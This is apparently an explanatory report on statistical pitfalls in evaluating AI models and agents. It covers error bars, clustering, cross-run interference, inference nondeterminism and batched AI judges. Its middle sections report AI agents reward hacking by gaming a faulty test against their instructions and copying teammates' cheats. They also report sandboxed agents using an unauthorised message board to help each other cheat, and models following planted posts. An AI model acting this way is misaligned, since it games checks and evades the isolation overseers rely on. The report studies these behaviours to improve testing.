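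Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, had reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the underlying models had reliabilities of 0.15 to 0.84, and adding any number of tasks would have raised these by at most about 0.1. The reliabilities for models are uncertain because most of the benchmarks with enough detail to check had only two scaffolds.

### Error bars in 2026

Chandrahas (2026) writes in *evalci* that the most common way to report results is still a single accuracy figure per model, with no test of the difference between models. When developers do plot error bars, they usually show one standard error on each side, according to Arawjo (2026) in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to assume it almost certainly does.

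Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports two tests of similar size with very different standard errors. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, and Anthropic ran each model 10 or 15 times on each. The standard errors are 1.6 to 2 percentage points, about what the binomial formula gives if every run is independent. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks with 10 or 12 runs each, but its standard errors are 3.5 to 4.5 points, more than twice the binomial figure. Anthropic almost certainly treated runs as the independent units in the first test and tasks in the second.

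Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 15 runs per task. If 60% of the variance in its results lies between tasks, the standard error is 1.0 points for its accuracy on these exact tasks and 4.8 points for its accuracy on similar new tasks. Pooling the runs as if they were independent gives 1.6 points, which is too large for the first and far too small for the second. Claude Opus 5 scored 52.3%, and whether luck could explain the 3.5-point gap depends on whether the reader cares about these tasks or similar new ones, and on the result of a paired comparison.

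Readers also need to know what a reported margin represents. In a test of harmful requests in seven languages, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time (± 0.73), compared with 96.34% (± 0.16) for Opus 5. Anthropic's table doesn't label the margins. If they are standard errors of independent estimates, the gap is 2.2 standard errors, but if they are 95% margins, it is 4.4. If the seven versions of each request were translations whose results had a correlation of 0.5, and the margins were calculated as if the versions were independent, the 2.2 and 4.4 would both halve.

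### Questions that nobody sampled

All the intervals for new questions depend on Miller's assumption that the questions were drawn at random, but usually they were not. For example, experts wrote the Terminal-Bench-Science tasks, and reviewers accepted some of them. There was no list of scientific tasks to draw from, so no task had an inclusion probability. A critic can reasonably ask what population the standard error refers to.

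Miller calls the population of questions hypothetical. Anthropic explains that the assumption is meant to support conclusions that would generally hold on a new test with the same distribution of question difficulty. On this reading, the interval describes an imagined population of similar questions that the same process could equally well have produced. This is a good answer to the narrow worry that one model beat another only because of which questions happened to be written. If a gap could easily vanish with a new batch of questions from the same writers, it is weak evidence even about the kind of task those writers had in mind.

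But the interval does not account for the difference between those questions and real use. Hardy and colleagues express the same reservation about their agent benchmarks. A tester who rejects the imagined population can report what NIST calls benchmark accuracy, with an error bar that covers only the randomness of the answers.

The choice of clusters also determines which new prompts count as "similar." Three contractors wrote AILuminate's prompts. If a tester treats groups of related prompts as clusters, the interval applies to new prompts from those same contractors. To cover prompts from other contractors, the tester would have to treat each contractor as a cluster, and three clusters are too few for a useful interval.

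When a set is selected by outcome, the imagined population must be selected the same way. For Humanity's Last Exam, that population consists of similar questions that the same group of models also failed. Likewise, a clustered interval for Gray Swan's 2,679 attacks would describe the successful attacks from another contest with similar participants and the same target models.

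## Agents in one test batch that influence each other

When AI agents can see each other's work, removing one from the test batch can change what the rest do. Statisticians call this interference, and it affects the failure rate itself as well as the error bar. Questions about the same passage tend to produce similar results, but they don't interfere with each other, because deleting one leaves the model's answers to the others unchanged.

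*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments that measured interference, using six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agent total counts each agent once per round it works, and 80% of it comes from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

### How one cheat spreads

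Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test. A program flagged likely cheats, and language models that weren't given the experimental condition checked the flagged cases.

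Luna agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 that worked for three rounds. Agents could open a file showing their teammates' code from the previous round, with any code that passed the visible tests labeled "accepted". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Copying probably doesn't explain that whole gap. Teammates worked on the same problem, and if one agent cheats on a problem, others are likely to cheat on it too, even without contact. The team instructions also included a sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests is accepted. With that sentence alone, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and no such sentence.

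Other experiments isolate the effect of copying. Vaid prepared the file in advance, using code from an agent that had cheated earlier, and ran the same problems equally often with each version of the file. Without a cheat in the file, 44% of Luna agents cheated, and with one accepted cheat 96% did. The same change took GPT-5.6 Terra's rate from 17% to 58%, while GPT-4.1 went from cheating 9% of the time to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat.

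Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer that decided which code to accept approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat still cheated. A rejected cheat still shows an agent how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents worked better, at least when the file had no labels. With one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 when there was one and two when there were two.

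One task can also affect the next when an agent does both in the same conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem whose file was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A tester who wants separate results should therefore start a new conversation for each task.

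### The failure rate depends on the arrangement

Suppose an agent cheats 1% of the time in the first round, when it can't see anyone else's work. In the second round, every agent in a team cheats if anyone cheated in the first, and nobody does otherwise. In a team of *m* agents, the chance that everyone cheats in the second round is

1 − 0.99ᵐ

The table shows what happens to 1,024 of these agents under four arrangements. For agents working alone, both rounds have a 1% rate.

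| Arrangement | Average share cheating in the second round | True standard error, in points | Binomial standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 agents alone | 1.0% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 256 teams of 4 | 3.9% | 1.2 | 0.61 |
| 64 teams of 16 | 14.9% | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| 4 teams of 256 | 92.4% | 13 | 0.83 |

The model and the task are the same in every row. The 1% rate is correct for agents working alone, but weighting can't turn it into the rate for a team of 256, because weighting only changes how much each result counts, and agents in a team produce different results. A developer who plans to deploy teams of agents has to test teams of a similar size, with similar access to each other's work.

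Everyone in a team gives the same result here, so the effective sample size is the number of teams. In the last row there are four teams of 256. The design effect is 256, the largest possible for teams of that size, so the binomial formula makes the standard error 16 times too small. A tester with a single team of 256 would see either 0% or 100%, and nothing in the data would show that another team could have given the opposite result.

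### Twelve networks of 256 agents

Real agents don't copy this reliably, so Vaid also measured how far one cheat spreads. In each of 12 networks, an agent saw six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code, leaving 191 live agents.

On one problem, with the honest agents silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the experiment, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These groups weren't chosen at random, because an agent whose neighbours copy its cheating then has cheating neighbours partly as a result of its own earlier behaviour. The networks show that cheating can spread from one agent to the next, but the experiments with prepared files are better evidence that copying causes cheating.

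Honest agents can also influence others. Some agents in the networks cheated before any neighbour had, so Vaid ran a follow-up in which agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test. Of these agents, 14% cheated, compared with none of the agents in same-sized teams who had an empty file.

On the other problem, none of the 3,055 submissions involved cheating, even though those networks also had planted cheaters. The experiment includes 9,167 results from live agents but covers only two problems, with opposite outcomes, so it can't show how far cheating would spread on a typical programming problem.

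### Randomising whole groups

In some networks, the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. After three rounds, cheating reached 12% in those networks, compared with 30% in networks where the honest agents stayed silent. Vaid assigned the warnings to whole networks, which matters because an agent that doesn't cheat also exposes its neighbours to less cheating.

Suppose a tester instead warned a random half of the agents in each network, and those agents passed the warning on. Both halves might then cheat 12% of the time. Comparing the halves would show no effect, although the warnings had prevented 60% of the cheating.

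The tester also needs several networks of each kind. Vaid's published counts imply four networks with warnings and four without on the problem where cheating spread. If warnings had no effect, the four warned networks would have the four lowest cheating rates in one of every 70 random assignments, so that result would be fairly strong evidence that warnings reduce cheating.

The same experiment compared clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, with random ones. Without warnings, cheating reached 26% in the clustered networks and 34% in the random ones, but the experiment seems to have had only two networks of each kind. Even if both random networks had higher rates than both clustered ones, chance alone would produce that order one time in six. Adding agents to each network would not change this, and Vaid acknowledges that the design had little power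 to detect a difference.

### Test runs that were supposed to be separate

Most testers run each agent in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and treat the runs as independent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents meant to work independently in the company's cybersecurity tests shared discoveries on an unauthorised message board and influenced each other's behaviour. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board to help each other cheat, according to Greenblatt (2026), whose organisation helped investigate the incident. When testers count the cheating runs in such a test, they can't treat the runs as 1,200 independent results.

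It is less clear how much the agents changed each other's behaviour. Redwood Research quotes one agent that recognised it was going outside its task but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Some might have cheated anyway. Vaid's prepared files avoid this problem because the agents didn't choose what to see.

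OpenAI has since begun measuring whether its models look for other agents. On the ExploitGym honeypot tasks described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol speculated in 43% of sampled runs about other agents and the possibility of contacting them. OpenAI reports under 4% for GPT-6 Astra, with arguable attempts at contact in 0.2% of cases.

Speculation doesn't make runs dependent if agents can't communicate. However, if 0.2% of runs include an attempt to communicate, a batch of 1,000 independent runs would have about an 86% chance of including at least one. If that agent's message reached a file store shared by all the sandboxes, it could affect many later runs.

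OpenAI also tested how models respond to messages from other agents. It gave them a browsing task without internet access but with a simulated message board. Posts on the board encouraged them to disclose private information or approve illicit access. The models found the board in almost every run, as OpenAI intended. Sol engaged with it in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%, while Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. When OpenAI repeated the test with dots, its always-on agents powered by Astra, they never engaged with the board.

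OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to provoke contact, so the 84% and 52% figures don't estimate how often agents interact in ordinary evaluations. The posts were also prepared in advance, so the test measures how a model reacts to messages, not whether live runs change each other. In internal testing, OpenAI also noticed communication between agents working for the same user in the same Codex software, which none of these measures covers.

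A tester can check for shared storage and messages between runs, and repeat some runs on fully separate systems. If agents shared a channel, it is safest to treat all the runs with access to it as one group.

### Answers that depend on server load

Runs can affect each other slightly even when agents can't communicate. On a shared server, setting a model's temperature to zero usually doesn't produce identical answers every time, though many testers expect it to. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains why.

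Computers round numbers as they add them, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Other users' requests can therefore affect an answer by changing the batch size, but their text has no effect on it.

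Thinking Machines asked Qwen3 235B to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

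The effect on scores is usually small, but it can matter in close comparisons. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), up to 9.8% of results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, changed between runs of the same prompt, and accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 64.3%. On tasks with short answers, at most 1.5% of results changed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that accuracy varied modestly on easier coding problems and more on harder ones when the batch size and hardware changed.

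Many of these changes cancel out. If 98 of 1,000 results flip in random directions, accuracy typically changes by only about one percentage point. But that is enough to reverse the ranking of two nearly equal models. A tester should therefore run both models at the same times and repeat the test, even at temperature zero.

### Judges that score several answers together

Interference can also occur during grading, after the agents have finished. To save money, testers sometimes put many answers into one prompt and have a judge grade each one, so each verdict can depend on the other answers and on the judge's earlier verdicts.

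Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had five small open models judge 2,000 social media comments for harm and grade 2,000 student answers, both one at a time and in random batches of 25. Moving the same items to new random batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions. Rewording the instructions or renaming the items' labels changed at most 8.4%. Larger models changed fewer decisions between batches, 6% to 15%. On an easier task, deciding whether a review was favourable, the small models changed only 3% to 4% of decisions.

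A check of overall accuracy would probably miss this, because most of the changes cancelled out. But the share of comments flagged as harmful can still shift a lot. Gemma 4 flagged 49% when it judged them one at a time and 31% in batches, while GLM-4 flagged 48% both ways.

Shuffling the answers doesn't fully solve the problem. Xie and Alanwar judged each batch in nine orders and took the majority verdict, but 52% to 60% of the disagreements between batches remained. Even a majority over 15 random batches disagreed with the one-at-a-time verdict on 8.4% to 17.8% of items. Batching therefore shifts some verdicts systematically, so a tester who corrects for judge errors has to measure those errors in the same kind of batch.

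In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) studied how one verdict affects the next. They gave three commercial models the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. This looks like a contrast effect, where a proposal seems better after a bad one.

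Up to 3.4 points of that 6.4-point gap could arise because every batch contained each proposal once, so after a weak proposal the remaining 29 were slightly stronger on average. But Li and Ding also fitted a model that accounts for each proposal's quality and the judge's strictness in each batch. In that model, an acceptance still made the next one less likely for all three judges.

Strictness also varied substantially between batches, so verdicts in one batch are not independent. Li and Ding recommend calculating uncertainty by resampling whole batches. They also warn that two groups of equal average quality can have different average acceptance rates if one group varies more. In one of their simulations, the usual test wrongly found a difference in 70.5% of cases instead of 5%. This problem depends on measuring quality in log odds. A tester who only wants to know the share of answers the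 judge counts as failures can still compare the raw rates.

For ambiguous cases, Xie and Alanwar recommend judging one answer per prompt and reusing the stored computation for the shared instructions, which keeps most of the savings from batching. If a tester must compare two models in batches, each batch should contain answers from both in random order. With separate batches, a contrast effect would make the weaker model look better than it is, because more of its answers would follow a failure.
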